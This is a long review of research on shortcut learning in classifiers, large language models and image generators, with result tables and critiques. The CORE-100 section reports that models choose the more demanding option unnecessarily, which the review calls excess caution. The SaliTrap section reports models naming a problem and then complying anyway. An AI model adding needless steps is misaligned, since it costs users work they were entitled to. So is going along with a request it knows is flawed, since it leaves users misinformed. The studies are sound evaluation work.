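Li and colleagues used a simple simulation to study when a generative classifier relies more on the core feature than on the spurious one. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature is y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets the feature's size. The other features are pure noise.

The log odds measure how strongly each feature favours one label. A core value x contributes 2x/σ², and the spurious feature contributes log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, whatever the value of B. If σ is 0.15, a typical core value of 1 contributes 89, so the shortcut hardly affects the answer. If σ is 0.6, the same value contributes only 5.6, and the shortcut can sometimes outweigh the core feature.

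The generative classifier in the simulation was linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It describes each class as a Gaussian cloud, with a separate centre for each class and the same spread for both. The spurious feature takes only two values, so a Gaussian describes it poorly. Its mean in the positive class is 0.8B and its variance is 0.36B², which leads LDA to count the shortcut as 2 · 0.8/0.36, or about 4.4, twice the correct amount. With σ at 0.6 and unlimited data, the accuracies would be as follows:

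| Rule | Shortcut agrees with label | Shortcut disagrees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Exact probabilities | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| LDA | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |

With σ at 0.15, all three rules would be almost perfect in both groups. So LDA's exaggeration of the shortcut substantially lowers its accuracy only when the core feature is unreliable.

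With limited data, the discriminative method also makes errors of its own. Li and colleagues compared LDA with logistic regression, using 1,024 noise features and σ = 0.15. Logistic regression fits the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which can mean using the shortcut for most examples and accidental patterns in the noise for the exceptions. It gave the shortcut substantial weight until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA gave the shortcut almost none with as few as 16. When σ was raised to 0.6, the ranking reversed, and LDA did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the exceptions.

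They then varied B and the strength of the noise, using only 32 training examples. With strong noise, logistic regression overfitted, so LDA did better on both measures. Logistic regression did better with weak noise. In between, logistic regression was better on average and LDA was better on the exceptions, the same pattern Li and colleagues saw on CelebA and CivilComments.

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison mixes two differences. LDA computes its answer from a formula that suits Gaussian data, while logistic regression searches for a boundary step by step. The team therefore trained two neural networks by gradient descent on similar data. One, with 17,410 parameters, predicted the label. The other, a density model called MADE with 18,440 parameters, predicted each feature from the label and the features before it.

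The discriminative network did better on average and in the worst group at every amount of data tested. Adding noise features brought MADE close to chance but barely affected the discriminative network. Making the core feature more reliable helped the discriminative network but made little difference to MADE. Kasa and colleagues found the same ranking with two small transformers and concluded that generative classification does not automatically protect against shortcuts.

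The experiment supports that conclusion, but MADE's errors suggest it fitted the data badly. The noise features have the same distribution under both labels, so an accurate density model would ignore them. It would also rely more on the core feature as σ fell, as the formula 2x/σ² requires. This version of MADE also gives each feature a single mean and variance, so it can't properly represent a feature that is usually near one value and sometimes near its opposite.

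Even with the same number of parameters, MADE has a harder task than the classifier, because it has to model every feature while the classifier only has to learn a boundary. This is a disadvantage of the generative approach. LDA avoids much of it by assuming the right distribution for most of the data, which a user with photographs or text cannot do.

### Shortcuts in writing style

Kasa and colleagues also tested pretrained language models on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. A language model rewrote the reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. In the most skewed training set, 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. The generative classifier was GPT-2, with the label placed before the review, and the discriminative classifier was BERT.

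GPT-2's worst-group accuracy fell to near zero, while BERT's was about 27%. The gap grew steadily as the link between style and sentiment became stronger. Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, but they also say they assigned the test styles at random. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with random styles, a group with zero accuracy would limit overall accuracy to about 75%. The 90% probably comes from test data with styles assigned as in the training set, where a rule based only on style would score exactly 90%.

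Label-first scoring may be especially prone to using style as a shortcut because style affects so many words. Suppose a review begins in Shakespearean English. An exact model would count the style once, as evidence of about 2.2 for "negative", and later archaic words would add nothing because the style is already clear. A model that has seen few positive Shakespearean reviews may keep giving archaic words too little probability after the "positive" label. An error of 0.2 per word adds up to 4 over 20 words, which could outweigh the evidence from the sentiment. Kasa and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also caution that BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of generative training.

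### A conflict over the position of the label

A language model that answers a question about a text produces the answer after the text. Training with the label last is therefore closer to ordinary use than comparing p(x | y) for every label. Li and colleagues found that it gave no protection on CivilComments, but on the same dataset Kasa and colleagues found it more robust than label-first scoring:

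| Autoregressive model | Label last: average | Label last: worst group | Label first: average | Label first: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 42 million parameters | 91.7% | 35.4% | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 30 million | 91.6% | 52.9% | 89.7% | 27.1% |
| Kasa and colleagues, 120 million | 92.1% | 54.0% | 90.0% | 36.7% |
| Kasa and colleagues, pretrained GPT-2 | 92.5% | 40.6% | 88.3% | 32.8% |

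Kasa and colleagues also trained models with 3.3 million parameters, and their label-first model scored 88.6% on average and 0% in the worst group. A shortcut is probably not the cause, because a model that called every comment non-toxic would get the same scores, though the paper describes the result as a complete failure on the hardest group. A small masked language model with the label last also had identical scores.

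This baseline also helps explain the results of the larger label-first models. About 89% of the comments are non-toxic, so a classifier can raise its worst-group accuracy but lower its average accuracy by labeling more comments toxic. The label-first model of Li and colleagues has lower average accuracy than a model that never predicts "toxic". They chose their training checkpoints by class-balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight. Kasa and colleagues chose theirs by a weighted F1 score, which gives the non-toxic label almost eight times as much weight as the toxic one. The two label-first results may therefore partly reflect different trade-offs between missed toxic comments and false alarms.

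The treatment of p(y) could have a similar effect within each study. A label-last model learns from its training data that toxic comments are rare. A label-first model that leaves out p(y) treats both labels as equally common, which multiplies the odds of "toxic" by almost eight. The general algorithm of Li and colleagues includes p(y), but their description of the text classifier compares only the losses on the text. Kasa and colleagues say they assume the labels are equally common. If both studies left p(y) out, the omission would favour label-first scoring in the worst group in both, so it could not explain why their rankings differ.

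The amount of data may contribute too. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared label positions on nine other text classification datasets, with every model trained from scratch. The label-first version was generally better with little data and the label-last version with a lot. CivilComments has 269,000 training examples, so this pattern fits the later results of Kasa and colleagues but not those of Li and colleagues. The 2025 study measured F1 scores and resistance to random noise in the text, but did not test shortcuts.

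None of these differences explains the label-last results. Selecting checkpoints by class-balanced accuracy should have helped the worst group, yet the label-last model of Li and colleagues scored 35.4% on that group, while the largest from-scratch model of Kasa and colleagues scored 54.0% with almost the same average. The gap is reversed for standard classifiers. Li and colleagues reported 53.3%, and Kasa and colleagues reported between 38.1% and 44.8% for their BERT models. The cause could be network design, training settings or chance, especially since Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for their language models. Training both versions from several seeds and comparing them at the same false alarm rate would show how much the position of the label matters.

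## Which shortcuts do large language models take?

The classifiers in the early studies learned their shortcuts from thousands of labelled sentence pairs. People usually give a chatbot a new task through a prompt, without retraining it, so its shortcuts must come from its earlier training or from the prompt. Researchers have found both kinds, and some shortcuts persist in models released in 2026.

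### Examples in the prompt

A prompt often includes a few solved examples, and the model infers the task from them. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models also pick up accidental features of the examples. Their prompts contained four labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The researchers added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut" to the examples with one of the labels, then added the same text to test reviews with the other label. A model that judges the sentiment of a review should ignore the addition.

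These are the accuracies on film reviews for OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022:

| Model | Ordinary reviews | With the planted word | With the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.1% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 96.0% | 75.4% | 62.3% |

The added text itself did little harm, since accuracy changed by less than seven points when the text appeared only in the examples and not in the test reviews. A biblical or Shakespearean writing style also worked as a trigger. In prompts with eight examples, a single planted sentence was enough to cause a large drop in accuracy.

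Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The largest OPT model lost the most accuracy in six of eight comparisons across four datasets, but it lost the least in the product-review comparison that used the planted sentence. The larger of the two GPT-2 models they compared lost far more than the smaller one, but the smaller one was already close to chance on ordinary reviews, so it had little accuracy to lose.

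The prompts were also ambiguous. If the planted sentence appears only in positive examples, "judge the sentiment" and "look for the sentence" fit the examples equally well. A larger model may be better at finding any pattern in a prompt, including one the user did not intend.

A hint can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a prompt mentioned that a famous professor favoured option C. Models tended to choose C whether or not it was right, and then wrote a justification for it.

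### The HANS heuristics in chat models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight chat models of the GPT-4 generation on Shortcut Suite, a collection of inference questions covering six shortcuts. Three are the heuristics from HANS: lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. For the other three, Yuan and colleagues altered ordinary MultiNLI pairs by appending an obvious truth such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis (negation), padding a sentence with repetitions of "and red is red" (position), or converting the premise to biblical English (style).

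GPT-4 answered 85.6% of the unaltered MultiNLI questions correctly, but only 54.3% with the added negation, 67.4% with the padding and 70.0% with the biblical premises. It also chose "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contained a negation, which is the specific error that the shortcut would cause. The other two drops are harder to interpret, because padded or automatically rewritten text may be more difficult to understand.

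Results on the HANS questions depended heavily on whether the prompt contained the question alone, three solved examples, or an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows accuracy on pairs where the heuristic wrongly suggests an entailment.

| Model | Subsequence: question alone | Subsequence: examples | Subsequence: step by step | Constituent: question alone | Constituent: examples | Constituent: step by step |
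|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 46.4% | 59.5% | 42.1% | 25.4% | 33.1% | 34.1% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 6.0% | 12.4% | 56.8% | 0.8% | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.8% | 3.1% | 44.7% | 34.9% | 1.6% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |

Yuan and colleagues report that larger LLaMA-2 models relied more on shortcuts unless they reasoned step by step. Accuracy fell steadily as size increased when the prompt included examples, but the 70B model did best of the three when given only the question. Its near-zero scores with examples are still strong evidence of a shortcut, because it scored 57.8% on ordinary MultiNLI questions with the same kind of prompt and so can't have been answering "entailment" to everything.

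Chain-of-thought prompting helped the 13B model most and improved many other results, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on subsequences by 12 points. When Yuan and colleagues asked the models how confident they were, the stated confidence rarely fell below 60% and was often far higher than the accuracy, especially on the shortcut questions. They found from the written reasoning that models were distracted by the padding, misread sentence structure, and drew conclusions that did not follow.

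All of these models are several generations old. The 2026 tests described below show whether shortcuts persist, but they do not directly update these scores because they use everyday decisions instead of planted words or inference labels.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied a less visible cue. Instructions about one subject often share a grammatical pattern, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. A model may learn to connect the pattern with the subject and pay too little attention to what the words mean. Shaib and colleagues tested this with five versions of a prompt:

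| Version | Example | Should the answer be "France"? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Yes |

The synonym, antonym and disfluent versions keep the grammatical pattern, while the paraphrase changes it and keeps the meaning. If a model answers "France" to the nonsense versions, it may be responding to the pattern, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France, whatever the question. To separate these explanations, Shaib and colleagues used the pattern from another subject. A model that memorised the link between Paris and France should still answer "France", but a model that relies on a link between the pattern and geography should not.

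They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a film, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral. A country fact might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". These are the results for the instruction-tuned models, with each fact in its own pattern and in one borrowed from another subject:

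| Version | 1B: own | 1B: borrowed | 7B: own | 7B: borrowed | 13B: own | 13B: borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

The drop from 92% to 51% in the 7B model rules out memorised pairs as the whole explanation. The antonyms made almost no difference as long as the pattern was right, so the model relied little on their meaning.

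The neutral wording makes the result less surprising, though. The sentence about Paris doesn't specify that the answer should be a country, and it could just as well end with "the Seine". After fine-tuning, the pattern indicates which kind of fact to give, so a pattern that always came with genres effectively signals a genre. The experiment shows that models can learn to use the pattern this way, but not that they prefer it when the words clearly state the question.

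The models apparently needed some familiar wording as well as the grammatical pattern. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% on the disfluent version, which keeps the same sequence of nouns, verbs and adverbs.

Shaib and colleagues then tested deployed models on tasks from FlanV2, a widely used collection of training instructions. They could not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen with which task, so they counted an instruction's pattern as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as a pattern from another subject if the model answered incorrectly. They then reworded both groups of instructions. The results below are for the synonym version, on judging the sentiment of tweets and on natural language inference.

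| Model | Tweets: familiar | Tweets: other | Inference: familiar | Inference: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

This sorting itself creates part of the measured gap, because an instruction that fails in its original wording will often fail with synonyms too, whatever the reason. GPT-4o's other inference results do not fit the explanation well either. With familiar patterns, it scored 89% on the antonym and disfluent versions, twice its score on the sensible synonym version.

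Shaib and colleagues attribute Llama-4's steady inference scores to memorisation, but on the tweets its accuracy with antonyms fell from 67% to 22%. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these instructions. The experiments with deployed models show that an instruction's phrasing matters, but the fine-tuning experiment is therefore better evidence for how the shortcut arises.

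### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question that became a popular test of chatbots. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four chatbots the user tried recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this question to study what happens when an obvious cue (the short distance) conflicts with an unstated requirement (the car has to be there). They point out that the right answer, "drive", is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model may generally favour driving. To check for this, they also asked about trips for which the car is not needed.

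The first experiment measured how strongly seven open models favoured "walk" over "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At 100 metres, six of the seven favoured walking to the car wash in all six phrasings of the question. This tendency weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the models' answers towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance.

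At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B favoured walking to the coffee shop by odds of about 4,400 to 1. For the car wash, it still favoured walking by about 130 to 1. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that preferred driving to the car wash, favoured walking to the coffee shop by only 2.5 to 1. A shift of similar size was enough to produce odds of 8 to 1 for driving to the car wash. Its right answer therefore came from a weak preference for walking in general. If the need to bring the car had determined the answer, distance would have made no difference.

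Li, Zhang and colleagues made the models choose immediately, before they could write out any reasoning, which is an important limit of the experiment. In the next test, HOB, 14 models could answer freely. It had 500 prompts, including 142 everyday decisions with a hidden requirement, on which the models averaged 84.2%. They did worst when an object had to be present at the destination, as in the car wash question, averaging 61.5% compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of requirement.

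GPT-OSS-120B got only 31.7% of these presence questions right, which fits the view that its success on the car wash did not come from recognising the requirement. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, average accuracy also depended on the cue's strength, rising from 70.0% with the strongest version to 84.3% with the weakest.

### Pairs that differ by one fact

For their most careful test, CORE-100, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ in a single fact. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible choice because a couch is too heavy to carry but a lamp is not. Five people judged every question, and the test includes only pairs for which at least four of them agreed on the answer to each question.

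The score is how often a model takes the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, minus how often it takes that option when the requirement is absent. A model that always drives would get 100% on the first rate but score zero. The last column of the table covers only the presence questions in which the requirement applies.

| Model | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Difference in points | Presence questions: needed |
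|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 84.3 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 81.6 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 79.5 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 71.4 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 65.3 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 63.7 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 | 47% |
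| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 | |

Every model chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than it missed a real requirement. This excess caution is itself a shortcut, because it earns full marks on any test where the hidden requirement always applies. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first on such a test because it never missed a requirement, but it ranks fourth when questions where the requirement doesn't apply are included.

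The car wash failure also persists, but unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the presence questions where the requirement applied, while GPT-5.4 was right less than half the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

### Results from newer models

The closest replication on newer models uses SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated. In one type, someone wants to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and the request is full of prices and distances that invite a calculation. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave these requests to 12 models and counted an answer as a success only if it pointed out the problem and refused the task.

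Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored highest, at 54.8%, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Answers were worse on average when the request contained more irrelevant numbers.

Wu and colleagues tested draft problems on a strong reasoning model, rewrote the ones it handled well, and kept versions that made it fail, so these rates do not indicate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The scoring also differs from CORE-100, where the right action is always one of two given options. That may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model on CORE-100, avoided the trap in only 14.4% of the SaliTrap problems and came tenth of 12.

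Some models identified the problem but still complied with the request. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers and avoided the trap in only 27.1%. Wu and colleagues put its rate of compliance after recognising a trap at 86.2%, but that figure excludes cases where it recognised the trap and refused. Including them lowers the rate to about 56%.

They then took such cases from four models and asked again, either revealing the problem or asking only about the relevant fact. With each method, all four models answered correctly in more than 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failures come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. The experiment supports this for the cases they selected, but in those cases the models had already mentioned the problem. It does not show what the models knew when they never mentioned it.

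Opper's *I want to wash my car* recorded one answer to the original question from each of two newer models. GPT-5.5 recommended walking, and Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving. One answer is little evidence of how reliable a model is, but GPT-5.5's answer shows that the original failure had not disappeared.

### Memorised answers, ambiguity and reasonable guesses

A model can answer a question correctly from memory without working through the steps. If it has learned a direct link between the Eiffel Tower and France, it can name the tower's country without first identifying Paris. Because this shortcut gives the right answer, only questions without a direct link reveal it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models answer multi-step questions, describes research in which accuracy fell nearly threefold when direct links could not help.

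Memorisation is a particular problem for the car wash question because it spread widely online in early 2026, and later models may have been trained on discussions of it. The paired questions partly correct for this, since a model that has only memorised "drive" will give the wrong answer when the car is not needed.

Some people also choose to walk. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a company that provides access to them, and only five answered correctly in every trial. In a companion poll of 10,000 people, 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Those who chose to walk may have misread the question or assumed that the car was already there. A wrong answer to this question alone therefore does not show that a model makes errors people don't, although most models did worse than people.

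CORE-100 addresses the ambiguity by excluding questions on which its raters disagreed. This makes a wrong answer easier to define, but it also inflates the human score, because that score comes from the same raters whose agreement determined which questions were kept.

It is harder to tell whether a model took a shortcut when its answer is also a reasonable guess about what the user wanted. If someone asks "Where is Paris undefined?", the most helpful response may be to assume a slip and answer "France". The borrowed patterns in Shaib and colleagues' experiment help separate the two explanations, because a model that was only correcting for likely slips should do so about equally often with any pattern. SaliTrap counts an answer as a failure if it warns the user and then provides the requested plan, though the warning may be all the user needs.

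A model used as a grader can make the same kind of error as the model it grades. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions and told it about the hidden requirement. When the requirement did not apply, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the automatic scoring on all 480 answers in the sample.

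### Effects of scale, instruction tuning and reasoning

Larger models are better at recognising the same question in different words. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on paraphrases rose from 53% at 1 billion parameters to 84% at 13 billion. But borrowing a pattern from another subject still lowered accuracy on the exact version by 51 points in the smallest model and 54 in the largest. Scale did not reliably help with hidden requirements either. On the presence questions in HOB, GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.7% and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.7%.

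The newest versions of Claude and GPT did better than their predecessors on SaliTrap. Their developers changed more than one thing between versions, so these gains cannot be credited to size alone.

Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not remove the main effect. OLMo-2 models with and without it were highly accurate with the familiar sentence pattern and much less accurate with a borrowed one. The models in the 2026 tests are also instruction-tuned, which may contribute to the SaliTrap failures in which a model describes a problem and then carries out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues did not compare versions with and without the tuning to test this explanation.

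The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to write long reasoning before answering, came second on CORE-100. Yet it answered only 57.8% of HOB's presence questions correctly and avoided the trap in 23.8% of the SaliTrap problems. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because they do not include an otherwise identical model without it.

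Prompting models to reason more had little effect on CORE-100 results. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told four models to think step by step, the difference between the two rates changed by at most 1.3 points. Some of these models already reason by default, so the instruction may have added little. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis gave a statistically reliable improvement, a 4.1-point rise in DeepSeek R1's score when it was asked to break the goal into steps.

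Two models improved greatly when Wu and colleagues told them to first check whether a task was feasible. But SaliTrap contains only impossible tasks, so it cannot show whether the instruction also makes models reject possible ones. On CORE-100, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions did have a side effect of this kind. The model chose the demanding option unnecessarily about five points more often, and its accuracy hardly changed when a requirement applied.

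The surrounding prompt can also cancel the benefit of reasoning. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving to the car wash in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only structured reasoning steps. When the same steps were part of a long prompt from a commercial product, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and six of 20 with another. With the second version, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those recommended driving, and the other four answers that recommended driving didn't mention it.

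## Which shortcuts do image and video generators take?

An image or video generator fills in the features of the output that the prompt or opening frames don't specify. It takes a shortcut when features that usually go together in its training data override the ones the user specified. Researchers have studied this in small models trained on data they built themselves, and in commercial models whose training data are mostly unknown.

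### Unusual combinations of attributes

The simplest case is a picture with two attributes that don't affect each other, such as a handwritten digit and its colour. *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) defines a generator as spurious if it can't combine such attributes faithfully. By this standard, a model may draw most of its 4s in cyan if most 4s in the training data are cyan, but it must be able to draw a pink 4 on request.

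*CoInD* (2025), the full version of the work, trained diffusion models on digits in ten colours and requested combinations of digit and colour in two ways. In joint sampling, the model receives both attributes at once and draws from p(x | 4, pink). In marginal sampling, it combines what it has learned about 4s in general and about pink digits in general. Marginal sampling is more flexible because it can also express requests such as "a 4 that is not green".

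Marginal sampling assumes that digit and colour are independent once the image is known. Bayes' rule then gives

p(x | 4, pink) ∝ p(x | 4) · p(x | pink) / p(x).

A diffusion model uses the score, the gradient of log p(x), to change a noisy image into a more probable one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the score for "4 and pink" is the score for 4, plus the score for pink, minus the unconditional score. For "4 and not pink", the model starts with the score for 4, subtracts the score for pink and adds the unconditional score.

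To test the assumption, Gaudi and colleagues used each diffusion model as a classifier. They compared the model's p(digit, colour | x) with the product p(digit | x) · p(colour | x) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions. The divergence is zero if the model treats the attributes as independent. They also measured conformity, the share of generated images in which separate classifiers found the requested digit and colour. In the last row of the table, the requested combinations were absent from the training data.

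| Combinations in the training data | Divergence | Conformity, joint sampling | Conformity, marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 0.16 | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, unequally common | 0.30 | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some missing | 2.75 | 33.14% | 7.40% |

The divergence between two probability distributions can't exceed 1 bit, so the value of 2.75 must be on another scale. The numbers are still useful for ranking the models.

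Gaudi and colleagues conclude that standard training does not teach a diffusion model to treat independent attributes as independent, even when every combination is equally common. In that case, however, the loss in conformity was under two points for requests that combined a digit and a colour. The loss was larger for requests that excluded a digit, with conformity at 81.6%.

When some digit-colour combinations were more common than others, the model still followed requests for both a digit and a colour almost perfectly, so it had not learned to substitute the digit's usual colour for the requested one. But it reproduced the association when Gaudi and colleagues asked only for a 4. The colours then had an entropy of 1.71 bits, about as varied as three equally common colours, although ten were available.

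This also suggests why marginal sampling did worse. Early in denoising, neither the digit nor the colour is visible. If most 4s are cyan and most pink digits are 7s, the score for 4 also pulls the image towards cyan, and the score for pink also pulls it towards a 7. These pulls conflict when the sampler adds the two scores to generate a pink 4.

The proposed fix is an extra term in the training loss,

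‖s(x | c₁, c₂) − s(x | c₁) − s(x | c₂) + s(x)‖²,

where s is the model's score and c₁ and c₂ are the two attributes. The term is zero when the joint score equals the combination used in marginal sampling. With unequal combinations, it raised conformity from 86.10% to 99.95%, and the colours of the 4s became about as varied as six equally common ones. For missing combinations, conformity rose from 7.40% to 52.38%. On rendered scenes with six labelled attributes, it rose from 51.6% to 91.1%.

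The fix worked much less well on photographs. Gaudi and colleagues trained a model on celebrity portraits with every combination of gender and smile except smiling men. When they requested smiling men, the fix raised conformity only from 2.5% to 8.6% with joint sampling and lowered it from 10.6% to 8.8% with marginal sampling, though the images were more realistic by a standard measure. The method also requires labels for the attributes and a decision about which should be independent.

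### Words that bring their usual scenery

Text-to-image models learn from captions, which don't specify which attributes should be kept separate. The prompt "a butterfly in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) calls this a contextual contradiction. The model associates butterflies with flowers, and a flower doesn't fit inside a hive, even though a butterfly could be in one.

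An image generator's attention maps can reveal spurious associations, because they show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In an image of a howling wolf, the maps linked the word "howling" to the moon as well as to the wolf's mouth. With the prompt "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, and the model did not replace the usual pen with a dart.

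GPT-4o rated how well the images matched their prompts on a scale from 20 (lowest) to 100 (highest). The table gives results for two open models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, with the original prompt and with a method called stage-aware prompting.

| Prompts | FLUX | FLUX, staged | SD3 | SD3, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoops: 500 scenes that defy common sense | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| Whoops-Hard: 100 difficult prompts from Whoops | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
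| ContraBench: 40 contextual contradictions | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

FLUX scored 93.5 on simple prompts without contradictions. The low scores on Whoops-Hard are partly due to selection, because Huberman and colleagues picked those prompts for their difficulty. They chose the ContraBench prompts because each clearly expressed a contradiction, so the score of about 57 there is better evidence of the problem.

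Stage-aware prompting relies on diffusion models settling the layout of an image before the details. With the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the early steps produce a night sky and a moon, and later steps cannot undo them. If the prompt begins with a dog and a bird and switches to the wolf and the bat after a few steps, the same model draws both animals in daylight. A language model writes the substitute prompts.

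The wolf example shows that the network can draw the requested scene, but the early influence of a word prevents it. Other failures had a different cause. For instance, the method could not make FLUX draw an empty swimming pool, even with suitable substitute prompts.

Newer image models still do worse on unusual scenes. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, wrote 1,092 sets of three prompts. One prompt describes an ordinary scene, another changes a law of nature and describes the visible result, and the remaining one gives only the changed law. These are some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader:

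| Model | Ordinary scene | Changed law, result described | Changed law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

All 14 models tested scored lower under changed laws. Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule, which sets both changed-law scores to zero if the ordinary image scores below 0.5.

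Lei and colleagues ran further tests on the ten open models to find the cause. Pairs of concepts that rarely occur together scored between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs. Replacing the name of an object or attribute with a description, which should weaken its associations, raised scores by 0.01 to 0.09. Both results suggest that learned associations are partly responsible, but the effects are modest. In a third test, the models had to apply rules to simple symbols, and they did badly even when the rules were true. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both real and altered rules. Much of the difficulty with changed laws therefore seems to come from a general weakness at applying rules, as Lei and colleagues also conclude.

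*GenOlympiad* (2026), a deliberately hard test that includes counterfactual instructions, covers more recent models. Nano Banana Pro again did best, scoring 40.0 overall under lenient marking and 23.9 under strict marking. Nano Banana 2 scored 25.4 and 12.4, and GPT-Image-2.5 was level with it.

### Balls that move too fast or too slowly

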